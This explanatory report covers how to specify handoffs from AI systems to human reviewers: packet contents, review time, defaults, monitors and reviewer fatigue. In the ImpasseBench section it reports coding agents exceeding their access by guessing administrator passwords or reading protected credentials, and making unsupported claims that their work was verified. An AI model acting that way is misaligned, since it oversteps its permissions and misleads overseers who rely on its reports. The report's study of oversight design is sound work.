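# How to specify the handoff from AI output to human review: information, format, review time and records

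## What a handoff to a human reviewer is

A handoff to a human reviewer is the step at which an AI system's output passes to a person who must check it or decide on it. This happens when a doctor signs a prescription that software has prepared, or when an engineer reads code that an AI agent has written. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The place in the process where the output changes hands is called a handoff point.

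Every handoff point has a design, even if it is only the software's default settings. The design determines what sends a case to the reviewer, what the reviewer sees and in what form, how long the reviewer has, and what happens next. A handoff specification is a written set of these rules. The review packet is the material that reaches the reviewer along with the output. The phrase "human in the loop" specifies none of this, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, calls instead for "a protocol rather than a button".

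### Five kinds of handoff point

Approval before an action is the strictest arrangement, since nothing happens until a person agrees. The company Doctronic runs a pilot in Utah in which an AI system processes prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorize every request in the pilot's first phase. Software teams often require approval only for certain types of action. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a policy that lets an agent restart a service without asking but requires a person to confirm each deletion of a code branch beforehand.

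When a reviewer gets a draft to edit and send, pressing "send" usually counts as approval, with no separate step. The study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch hospital who sent 919 replies to patients over 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases, but only about a quarter of all the replies used more than a tenth of the suggested text. One draft told a patient to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample, because norovirus can linger that long. The clinician's own reply said four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

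A third kind of handoff begins with a monitor, an automated system that checks other systems' work and flags suspicious or uncertain cases. This kind of flag does not hold up the work until someone reviews it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The agent's run ended 2.5 hours after the review began.

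An agent can also ask for help itself, which is called escalation. In *Task2Hand* (2026), a coding agent designs robot hands and tests each design against a series of requirements. It escalates when fixing one failure would undo an earlier success, when none of its proposals improves the design, when the test results conflict, or when it isn't authorized to take the next step. The person receives the current design, the earliest failed requirement with the evidence for it, and at most three options with their expected cost and risk. They answer with a single decision. Escalation depends on the agent noticing the problem, so when it is confidently wrong, only a monitor or a later check can catch the error.

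The last kind is a check on a sample of outputs after they have taken effect. It can protect the people in those cases only if the error is still reversible, but it can also show how often the system errs. Doctronic's pilot moves to this arrangement in its second phase, when the company checks 10% of the AI's decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

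The same work can move from one kind to another. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a second Utah pilot, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The job site Indeed moved in the opposite direction when it paused a feature that applied for jobs automatically and kept the version in which job seekers review a draft before it goes out. The company attributed the change to user feedback.

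### The seven parts of a specification

A full specification covers the trigger, the information, the format, the review time, the possible decisions, the default if nobody answers, and the record. Most systematic thinking about these parts comes from design proposals, and trials are scarce. But written specifications exist in practice. According to the National Law Review, the contract between Utah and Doctronic has a schedule that covers approval pathways and a case review process with phases and benchmarks.

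The trigger is the condition that sends a case to a person. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, triggers a handoff when the agent's confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible (such as deleting a database or transferring money), or when the agent has gone into a loop or used up its allotted steps. Designers can fix such conditions in advance, and they can also let the software that coordinates the agents start a review while the work is running, for instance when costs pile up or behavior looks unusual. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) provides for both. Without a considered trigger, people tend to get every case or none. A large New York health system had AI draft a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a response. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider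 Communication* (2025) found that staff used 19.4% of the drafts and that the unneeded ones added to the burden of review.

Information is what the packet contains. If nobody specifies it, the reviewer gets whatever the system produces, which may be only a risk score. Jarmak points out that a reviewer given only a score must either redo the monitor's investigation or trust its result. What the reviewer needs also depends on which errors are likely. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions are particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. If the packet contains the note but no record of the consultation, the reviewer can check for omissions only from memory.

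Format is the order, length and layout of that information in the packet. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, gives its human reviewers a fixed template containing the user's aim, the relevant policy, the disputed part of the agent's work, the state of the environment before and after, and the verdicts of two automated judges with a summary of why they disagree. Without a specified format, a packet can contain all the required information and still be useless because the reviewer can't find the decisive event among thousands of lines of logs.

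Review time includes both the deadline and the hours qualified reviewers have available to meet it. Organizations find the deadline much easier to write down. If the specification omits review time, the length of the queue determines it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a formal contract for high-risk agents that includes queue length and reviewer workload. Under this contract, a named reviewer who lacks the capacity to answer in time does not count as oversight.

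Reviewers should have more options than yes and no. In *Spatial Action Review* (2026), a tool for checking how AI models read electron microscope images, the supervisor can accept the result, escalate it to an expert, hold it for a stricter check, or flag it as a case for revising the model. If reviewers can only approve or reject an output that is right except for one detail, they must either pass the flaw or discard the work. The system also needs to enforce the reviewer's decision. Jarmak audited an approval queue she had built and found scripts that ran the action anyway when a component was missing. She concluded that such a gate "records assent and nothing more".

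A handoff also has a default, which is what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond by the deadline. If the specification doesn't state one, the software will still either go ahead or leave the case pending indefinitely. Under Zabolotnii's rule, a missed review leads to a delay or a stop, "never auto-approval". That seems right for a bank transfer, but less so for a prescription renewal, where a patient may run out of medicine while the request waits. A specification for such a case would have to name someone else who must act.

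The record preserves what the reviewer saw, what they decided, the reason they gave, and which version of the output the decision covered. In Zabolotnii's contract, an approval lapses if the output, the input, the context or the rules change before the action takes place. If an approval isn't tied to a version, a person's approval of Monday's draft can be applied to a Tuesday revision that nobody has read.

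Published guidance often covers only a few of the seven. In *RAIUC04-BP02 Identify human oversight opportunities*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises customers on where to place human review and what to show reviewers, such as explanations, confidence scores and similar cases. The guidance doesn't cover deadlines, defaults or records.

### The reviewer's two errors

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. The miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that pass review. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, so it includes both good corrections and needless ones.

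Two reviewers can have the same override rate but very different miss rates. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. One reviewer rejects 70 outputs, 30 faulty and 40 sound. Another also rejects 70, but only 10 of them are faulty. Both have an override rate of 7%, but the first missed 20 of the 50 faulty outputs, a miss rate of 40%, while the second missed 40, a miss rate of 80%.

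Anyone can calculate an override rate from a log that counts edits as well as refusals. Edits matter because, as in Jarmak's example, a reviewer may approve every database query but only after correcting it. The approval rate is then 100%, even though every query would have been wrong without the reviewer. A miss rate is harder to calculate because someone must know which outputs were faulty. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose seeding real work with known errors and counting how many get through monitoring and human review combined. This combined miss rate can be much higher than the reviewers' own. If monitors pass 90% of the faults to reviewers and reviewers catch 80% of those, 28% of all faults get through, although the reviewers missed only 20% of the faults they saw.

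Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, raises the miss rate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms: errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

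A reviewer who accepts a machine's wrong answer might have reached the same answer alone, so counting every accepted error could overstate the machine's influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a measure that avoids this problem by counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on a machine even when it is right. Frequent false alarms are one common cause of people ignoring an automated aid. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of military cadets with the general public, treats both tendencies as problems but puts more weight on automation bias, because today's AI errors tend to be plausible. It also cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that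 was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of a better system's errors, though fewer could still get through in total because the system makes fewer.

Rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without examining them, looks much the same in a log but doesn't require trust in the machine. A reviewer with 300 cases and one hour may rubber-stamp them while expecting some to be wrong.

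### More output than reviewers can check

AI output has grown much faster than the number of people who can check it. Jarmak cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe were producing more than 1,300 code changes a week by March 2026, all still subject to human review. The imbalance is greater inside the AI laboratories. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026, and that people at the leading companies review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. Adding reviewers at that pace is unrealistic, so the debate is about how to use the existing ones.

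One view is that every handoff should include a complete, structured packet, so that reviewers spend their time judging rather than searching for evidence. A second is that people should see only the cases that need them, with automated checks handling the rest. A third is that the order of steps matters most, so reviewers should record their own answer before they see the AI's. The most skeptical view is that case-by-case review is unreliable, however well designed, so protection against bad outputs must come mainly from elsewhere.

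Much of this disagreement is about questions that evidence could answer, such as which information and format help a reviewer find errors, how long a proper review takes, and what reviewers do when they have less time. Other questions are what a signed record proves about the checking behind it, and how an organization can test a handoff design in real use before it has to depend on it.

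## The view that every handoff should carry a complete, structured packet

If an output comes with no account of how the AI produced it, the reviewer has to reconstruct one before judging anything. For a coding agent's change, that means working out what the task was, which files the agent touched, which tests it ran and what it gave up on. People who want a complete packet at every handoff think many reviews fail at this step. Reconstruction takes time the reviewer may not have, two reviewers will do it differently, and when the queue is long it is the easiest step to skip.

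They would fix the fields in advance for each handoff point, so that every packet covers the same questions in the same order. The best argument for this is that it makes omissions visible. If an agent's free-text summary never mentions the tests, the reader can't tell whether they passed, failed or never ran. In a form with a line for test results, the same omission shows up as a blank, and software can block any packet with a blank field.

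### The model from hospital shift changes

Hospitals had this problem long before AI did. When one doctor goes off shift and another takes over, the incoming doctor depends on what the outgoing one remembers to mention. I-PASS is a fixed format for that conversation, and its letters stand for five parts:

- **Illness severity** is a quick grade, such as stable or unstable, that shows the listener which patients need the most attention.
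- **Patient summary** covers why the patient is in hospital, what has happened since and what the plan is.
- **Action list** sets out what the incoming doctor has to do, and by when.
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning** covers what might go wrong during the shift and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver** means that the incoming doctor repeats the main points back and asks questions, so that the outgoing doctor can catch a misunderstanding.

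Starmer and colleagues tested a program built around this format in nine pediatric residency programs in the United States and Canada, and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014. They compared error rates before and after the hospitals adopted it, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Harm that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, as expected, since better handovers shouldn't affect it. Handovers took about as long as they had before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

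Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, but the study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so other changes over the same period may account for some of the improvement. Besides introducing a form, the program trained the residents, had senior doctors observe handovers and give feedback, and ran a campaign to keep the habit going. The results don't show how much the five parts would have achieved without this support.

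The receiver's job is also different. An incoming doctor mainly has to take over the patient's care, and can ask questions of the outgoing doctor, a colleague with similar training. Someone reviewing an agent's work has to judge whether both the work and the agent's report of it are right. So I-PASS is fairly good evidence that a fixed format, combined with training, stops people from forgetting to pass things on, but much weaker evidence that such a format helps a receiver catch the sender's mistakes.

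### The fields proposed for AI agents

One approach is to hand over everything. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) has one agent watch another for signs of trouble, such as repeated identical calls to the same tool. When it finds one, it gives a person the full conversation log, the original request, any partial outputs, the state of the task at the moment of failure and a summary of the watched agent's reasoning. Xu reports that monitoring raised the success rate from 75.8% to 83.6%, but the packet can't account for much of that gain, because only three of the 517 monitored runs involved a handoff and only one of those counted as a success. The experiment was presumably a simulation, since the unmonitored runs averaged about ten microseconds, far too short for any call to a language model.

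*A2H* goes to the other extreme. In its worked example, an agent traces a crash to a configuration problem, and an engineer receives a card with a short summary and two buttons, one to patch the production system and one to patch the canary, a small trial deployment. Later the agent needs permission to restart the production cluster and stays suspended until someone answers. A card like this takes seconds to answer, but the engineer has only the agent's summary to go on, so if the diagnosis is wrong, both options are wrong.

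Jarmak takes a middle course, wanting every escalation to include eight items: who owns the decision, what outcome is at stake, the supporting evidence, the available options, a recommended action, why the software can't decide, which work is on hold, and what will restart it. I-PASS has no counterpart to the last two because a patient's care continues through a shift change. An agent's work can stop during a handoff, so the packet needs to show whether it has. If the agent continues while awaiting an answer, the reviewer may reject a step that later steps already depend on.

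For finished work, Jarmak has the team write down each claim that the reviewer must establish before accepting it. Where possible, the team attaches something that could prove the claim false, such as a test, a replay of the run or a result from an isolated copy of the system. The team marks claims with no such check as matters for expert judgment. An explanation from the agent counts as evidence only if it makes one of these checks possible. For example, the claim "existing customers will notice no difference" would need a test that fails if they would notice one. Jarmak presents much of the scheme as a design convention. She uses a related escalation scheme in her own system, but she hasn't measured its effect on reviewers' time, the depth of their reviews or the number of defects they miss.

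*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) standardizes the messages that people and agents exchange. In its main example, a customer-support agent drafts a reply to a refund request and proposes a credit above its limit, which triggers a request for review. The reviewer can approve, reject, override, abstain or escalate, and each response is a separate message type with its own fields. An override approves an edited version and includes the exact edits, the reviewer's reason and an optional mark showing whether the reviewer reworded the agent's decision or replaced it. An agent can also abstain, giving a category of reason such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority. For a small question in the middle of a task, such as whether the customer should get a refund or a replacement, the agent sends a "whisper" with fixed answers,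 a deadline and a default.

These types make the reviewer's answer precise, but they don't specify the content of the work. In another example from the paper, a support team hands over to the next shift at three in the morning. The most important fact is that one draft reply quotes an outdated shipping policy and nobody should approve it as it stands. That fact is in a free-text note, and a tired shift lead could easily have left it out. Shahid and colleagues also say their protocol can't prevent an agent from inventing a citation or a person from approving without reading.

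A stuck agent needs to send a different packet from one that has finished. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) has a "Consultation Request Pack" for an agent that needs human input to continue and a "Merge-Readiness Pack" for work that the agent considers complete. Someone answering a question mainly needs to know where the work stands, while someone approving a change needs to know whether the change is correct. None of these authors tests whether reviewers with fuller packets find more errors.

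### What agents leave out

There is better evidence on what agents put in a packet when they write one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark called ImpasseBench to measure what coding agents do, and what they report, when something in their working environment gets in the way. They took 102 repair tasks from ten Python code repositories and broke the environment in one of 12 ways:

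| What the blocker does | The blockers |
|---|---|
| Makes outside help necessary | Read-only file system; no disk space; source files the agent can't read; source files it can't change; a missing software package; a sandbox (the isolated computer the agent works in) that fails early |
| Prevents testing but leaves some useful work possible | Test files the agent can't read; a damaged Python installation; a sandbox that fails after the agent has edited the code |
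| Clears up on a retry | A version-control command that fails once; a sandbox that fails twice |
| Makes the task pointless | The reported bug is already gone |

Eight models each attempted the tasks once with ordinary tools and once with an extra tool for escalating to a person, for a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. Even with only the ordinary tools, an agent could stop honestly by ending its run and marking the work as unverified. For each lasting blocker, the researchers defined what an agent must observe to have sufficient evidence of the problem. If an agent can't change a source file, for example, it must have had an edit refused and must also have either seen that another user owns the file or tried and failed to change the permissions.

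On the six blockers that need outside help, agents with ordinary tools collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, typically within eight steps. Yet 34.0% of runs continued until they hit the step limit. In some of these, the agent tried to guess administrator passwords or read protected credentials, always after it had collected sufficient evidence. Adding the escalation tool, with instructions for using it, cut the share of runs that hit the limit to 6.7%. The share with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence had been collected fell from 3.89% to 0.68%, though some of that drop may reflect shorter runs, which leave fewer chances to do something unsafe.

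The tool also produced a few needless handoffs. When the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, the agent escalated in ten of 816 runs without having written any fix. Nine of those ten runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. All ten failed the task, though a retry would have let the agent continue.

Each escalation ended the run and filed a ticket. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from the six blockers that need outside help, showing it only the task and the ticket. It scored four items as missing, partly specified or fully specified:

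- the blocker
- the agent's progress, meaning what it had done, what remained and what it had verified
- the request for help
- the resume condition, an observable sign that work can continue

It also gave each ticket an overall rating, based on whether the recipient could act on it straight away.

In this exercise, 815 tickets (25.9%) were rated "partial" overall, meaning that the recipient would need an important clarification first. Separately, 1,125 tickets (35.7%) only partly specified the agent's progress. Of these, 793 were also rated partial overall, while the other 332 were still good enough overall. The remaining items were almost always complete. Only ten tickets fell short on the blocker, 14 on the resume condition and one on the request.

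The design of the ticket may explain this pattern. The escalation tool had fields for the evidence, the attempted fixes, the reason for needing help, the requested action and the resume condition, but none for progress. Agents filled in the fields they were given and often left out progress, as supporters of fixed fields would predict. Chen and colleagues recommend that such forms prompt for saved changes, unfinished work and verification status (what the agent has tested, what failed and what it didn't check). They didn't test a form with those fields, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

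The ratings may be unreliable. The judge was also one of the eight models under test, and its own tickets got the highest share of "sufficient" ratings, at 92.1%. It didn't know which model had written each ticket, but it could still have favored its own style. The researchers haven't measured whether people would agree with its ratings. The judge also didn't see the run, so a well-written ticket with false contents could get full marks.

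Models that escalate often do not necessarily escalate well. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, filed a ticket in 82.0% of runs on these blockers, but only 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a smaller model from Alibaba, filed one in just 19.7% of runs, but 86.9% of its tickets were sufficient. The difference in frequency reflects what each model does by default when it is stuck. With ordinary tools, Kimi kept working until the limit in 87.1% of runs, but it readily filed tickets once it had that option. Qwen already tended to stop early and mark its work as unverified, and it mostly continued to do so.

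The difference in quality comes almost entirely from the progress item. Kimi fully specified its progress in 36.9% of tickets and Qwen in 82.2%, while both scored above 99% on everything else. It isn't clear why. Easy-to-report blockers can't fully explain the gap. Early sandbox failures produced 63 of Qwen's 107 tickets, but on that blocker 90.5% of Qwen's tickets were sufficient, against 34.0% of Kimi's. Run length may contribute, since longer runs are harder to summarize and Kimi made about 45 further calls there after it had sufficient evidence, compared with about six for Qwen. But it can't be the whole explanation either, because Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 made only three such calls and just 22.5% of its tickets were sufficient. Perhaps Qwen, which rarely escalated, did so mostly in runs it had already diagnosed well.

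When the sandbox fails early, the agent has usually changed nothing, so there is very little progress to describe. Under the rating rules, a ticket that included "no changes saved" counted as having a complete account of progress. Many tickets apparently omitted this, so their recipients would have had to check for themselves whether the agent had left a half-finished fix.

### A worked specification for a refund service

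Suppose a retailer's refund service sometimes pays a customer twice. When the payment provider is slow to respond, the service treats the request as failed and sends it again. A coding agent fixes this by attaching a key to each refund so the provider can recognize and ignore repeated requests. The team had already written the following handoff specification for agent changes to the service. The times are illustrative.

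| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Every agent change to code that moves money goes to a person before it joins the main version. |
| Information | The task, the change, each claim the reviewer must accept with its check, the verification status, the way to undo the change, and a recommendation. |
| Format | One page in a fixed order, with untested claims first and a link from each result to its log. Software rejects a packet with an empty field, but "none" is a valid entry. |
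| Review time | 30 minutes of a payments engineer's time, within four working hours. |
| Possible decisions | Approve; approve but hold the release until a named check passes; request changes; reject; pass to the head of payments. |
| Default | After four working hours, the packet goes to a second named engineer. The change never goes ahead without an answer. In the meantime, the engineer on call may switch off automatic retries. |
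| Record | The version of the code and the packet, the decision, the reason, and any untested claims the reviewer accepted. A new version needs a new approval. |

Customers keep getting double refunds until someone approves a fix, so the default gives a person on duty a temporary way to stop these refunds. The last item in the record adapts the incoming doctor's read-back from I-PASS by requiring the reviewer to write down which untested claims they are accepting.

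This is the packet that arrives with the agent's change:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Stop duplicate refunds when the provider is slow to respond. | Task tracker |
| Change | Three files, 84 lines added and 12 removed. The service now builds a key from the order number and sends it with each refund. | Version control for the counts, agent for the description |
| Claim: the real provider ignores a repeated key | **Not tested.** The agent had no access to the provider's test system. | Required-check list against test log; reason from agent |
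| Claim: two partial refunds on one order both go through | **Not tested.** | Required-check list against test log |
| Claim: refunds already in the queue at release are safe | **Not tested.** They have no key, so a retry could still pay twice. | Agent |
| Claim: other refunds work as before | 213 of 214 existing tests pass. One test of currency rounding fails, both with and without the change. | Test log |
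| Claim: a repeated request pays only once | Passes with a simulated provider. The same test fails on the old code. | Test log |
| Undoing the change | Switch off the key in the settings. **Not tested.** | Agent |
| Recommendation | Approve, but hold the release until someone has tried it with the provider's test system. | Agent |

A free-text summary of the same work might have read "duplicate refunds fixed, new test passes", which is accurate as far as the tests go. The packet shows that the key comes from the order number and that nobody has tested two partial refunds on one order. From those two facts, an engineer who knows payments can work out that a customer who returns a shirt on Monday and a pair of shoes on Thursday would get only the first refund, because the provider would treat the second as a repeat. The right decision is to request changes, even though the agent recommended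 approval.

The 213 passing tests would not have revealed this if the simulated provider behind them ignores the key, as is common. This is also a weakness of the packet, because it reports how many tests passed, but the reviewer would have to open the log to learn what those tests could detect.

### When the AI fills in its own packet

One objection is that an AI that writes the packet will leave out whatever it overlooked in the work. An agent that didn't think of partial refunds when it wrote the code probably won't think of them when it lists what it hasn't tested. A tidy form could make this worse, because a packet that looks complete gives the reviewer less reason to look beyond it.

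An agent's own verification status is especially hard to rely on. In the main ImpasseBench experiment, agents marked their work as verified in 5,674 of the runs that the researchers considered for checking. The existing audit supported 37 of those claims, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved, so the share of false claims could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99%. Researchers with complete logs haven't settled most of these claims, so a reviewer with half an hour and a line reading "verified: yes" won't be able to settle one.

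Supporters of the packet can reply that the AI needn't fill in every field, because software can copy the error messages, commands and test results from the logs. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this with Qwen3-Coder 30B on 102 new tasks. A simple monitor checked the agent's tool output for signs of a lasting blocker. When it found any, it reminded the agent to consider what work was still possible and gave it a ticket template that already contained the recorded errors and attempted fixes. The agent still had to describe the remaining work, the help it needed and the condition for resuming.

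The researchers then applied a strict standard to the tickets. Quoted errors had to appear in the log, claimed attempts had to match commands the agent had run, the ticket had to be complete, and the agent had to have good reason to escalate. Without the monitor's help, the agent escalated in 83 of 510 runs, and none of those escalations met the standard. With it, the agent escalated in 217 runs, and 108 of those escalations met the standard. After each escalation, a script repaired the environment and let the agent continue, and the share of tasks it eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

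That is encouraging, although the reminder and the template came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The monitor gave no help with early sandbox failures, and none of the 59 escalations for those failures met the standard. This suggests that the help mattered, though those failures may also be harder to diagnose. Earlier, an AI judge that saw only the tickets had found 86.9% of this model's tickets sufficient. The tasks were different and the strict standard covers more than accuracy, but a ticket can clearly read well and still fail a comparison with the log.

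Copying from logs did not stop overclaiming. Over the complete runs, including the work after the repair, the number with an unsupported claim of verification went from 22 to 32 out of 510, a difference that could be due to chance. The template supplied evidence about the blocker but did not constrain what the agent later claimed about its finished work. For this reason, the test results in the refund packet come from the test system, and the agent can't edit them.

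"Not tested" is the hardest field to fill automatically, because a test log records only the tests that ran. The refund specification therefore includes a list of required checks, which software compares with the log. Partial refunds appear in the packet only because someone on the team had put them on that list, perhaps after an earlier accident. The agent wrote the line about refunds already in the queue. If it had missed that risk, software could not have added it from a log, and the reviewer would have had to think of it.

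## The view that people should see only the cases that need them

The refund packet takes a payments engineer half an hour to review. If agents send 40 changes like it in a week, reviewing them takes 20 hours, half of one engineer's job, and the agents could send 400. People who favor selective review agree that a good packet helps, but they think the number of packets matters more. They want automated checks to handle routine cases, so that a person sees only those where human judgment is likely to change the outcome.

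Supporters of this view argue that attention is scarce and that approving everything trains people to approve. Someone who has just approved 60 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and will probably only glance at it.

### What people do when they have to approve everything

Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its original default mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published a few months later, gives a figure of 97%.

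A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. But by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, constant approval requests led to very little review.

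Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that can replace the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

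The testers had no code of their own at stake, so an engineer working on a live database would presumably be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a mode that lets its agent run longer. The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss because all the testers worked in the same setting. It could still overstate the effect of fatigue if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

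Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, looking at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random and an AI model graded the harm.

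Claude Code users respond differently when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task. They reject 39% of plans, though often just because they would prefer another one, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch. It suggests that they pay attention when the decisions are few and they can see what is at stake. Supporters of selective review want more handoffs like the plan and fewer like the prompt. A Swedish breast-screening trial applied a similar idea, using an AI risk score to decide whether one radiologist or two read each scan.

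### When a case is worth a reviewer's time

A simple rule for choosing the cases compares the expected benefit of a review with its cost. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error if there is one, L the loss if a wrong output goes through, and c the cost of the review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, a share 1 − d of errors still gets through, so the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Review is the cheaper choice when

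p × d × L > c

If a wrong output costs $5,000, a review costs $15, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, review pays for itself when the chance of error is above 0.5%. The last row of the table keeps the higher chance of error but uses the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment.

| Chance of error (p) | Catch rate (d) | Expected saving (p × d × L) | Worth $15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | $60 | Yes |
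| 0.2% | 60% | $6 | No |
| 2% | 13.6% | $13.60 | No |

A permission prompt takes seconds and costs far less than $15, so the last row isn't an estimate for Claude Code. It illustrates how an inattentive reviewer can make even a fairly risky case not worth sending. If routine cases reduce reviewers' attention, each one also lowers d for later cases, so its real cost is more than $15. When reviewers have no spare time, c must also include the value of what they would otherwise have reviewed. The team would then rank cases by expected saving per minute and review the highest first.

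The rule does not account for the fact that reviewers also reject some sound outputs. If a reviewer rejects 2% of sound outputs and each rejection causes $200 of repeated work, that adds about $4 to the cost of every review and raises the break-even chance of error from 0.5% to about 0.63%.

The idea is much older than AI agents. In papers from 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to identify a character and set it aside for other handling, such as inspection by a person. If a correct answer carries no penalty, the machine should decline whenever its chance of error is greater than the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error. This is the rule above with d set to 1, because Chow gave declining a fixed penalty and did not model errors the person might then make.

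Later work on "learning to defer" also accounts for the person's mistakes. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained a model to decide which cases to pass on, based partly on how the particular decision-maker tends to err. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that if the only aim is accuracy, the model should defer when the person is more likely than the model to be right about that case. High uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to involve someone. In the refund example, nobody had tested whether the payment provider ignores a repeated key. An engineer can't find that out by reading the code, so d is close to zero for that claim, however likely it is to be false. The claim should be tested before it is sent to a reviewer.

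To use the rule, a team also has to estimate L and p. L is often easier, since a refund, for example, has an amount. In the refund case from Shahid and colleagues, a reviewer changes the agent's proposed credit to an amount above a second limit, and the case then goes to another reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode also sorts actions partly by L. Anthropic lets the agent read files without a check because reading changes nothing, and lets it edit files inside the project because version control can undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do real damage go to the classifier, the model that decides whether to block them.

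An estimate of p can come from the error record for that type of case or from the AI's own confidence. Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the outputs with a stated 2% chance of error are wrong. An agent that abstains gives a fairly strong sign that p is high, whereas one that times out may just have lost its network connection. Shahid and colleagues' protocol distinguishes abstentions from timeouts, so a system can send abstentions to a reviewer and retry timeouts.

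### Why most flags are false

Selective review usually depends on a monitor to find the risky cases, and when real problems are rare, most of the monitor's flags will be wrong. Suppose a company runs one million agent sessions, of which 100 contain a problem. If its monitor detects 90% of the problems and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it will flag 90 sessions with problems and about 1,000 harmless ones.

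| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions with a real problem | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless sessions | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

If 100 of a million sessions are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will produce 90 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve is real. The share is this low because harmful sessions are so rare. If 10,000 of the sessions were harmful, the same monitor would produce 9,000 true flags and 990 false ones. Better detection barely helps when problems are rare. Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful sessions, about ten of every eleven flags would be false. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

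The flags are still well worth reading. With the earlier figures for loss, catch rate and cost, a one-in-twelve chance of a problem makes a review worth about $248, compared with its cost of $15. Reviewing all 1,090 flags would cost about $16,000, while reviewing every session would cost $15 million and bring a person only ten more real problems. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder. A reviewer who correctly dismisses eleven out of twelve flags may start dismissing them out of habit, much as a Claude Code user may approve the fiftieth prompt without reading it.

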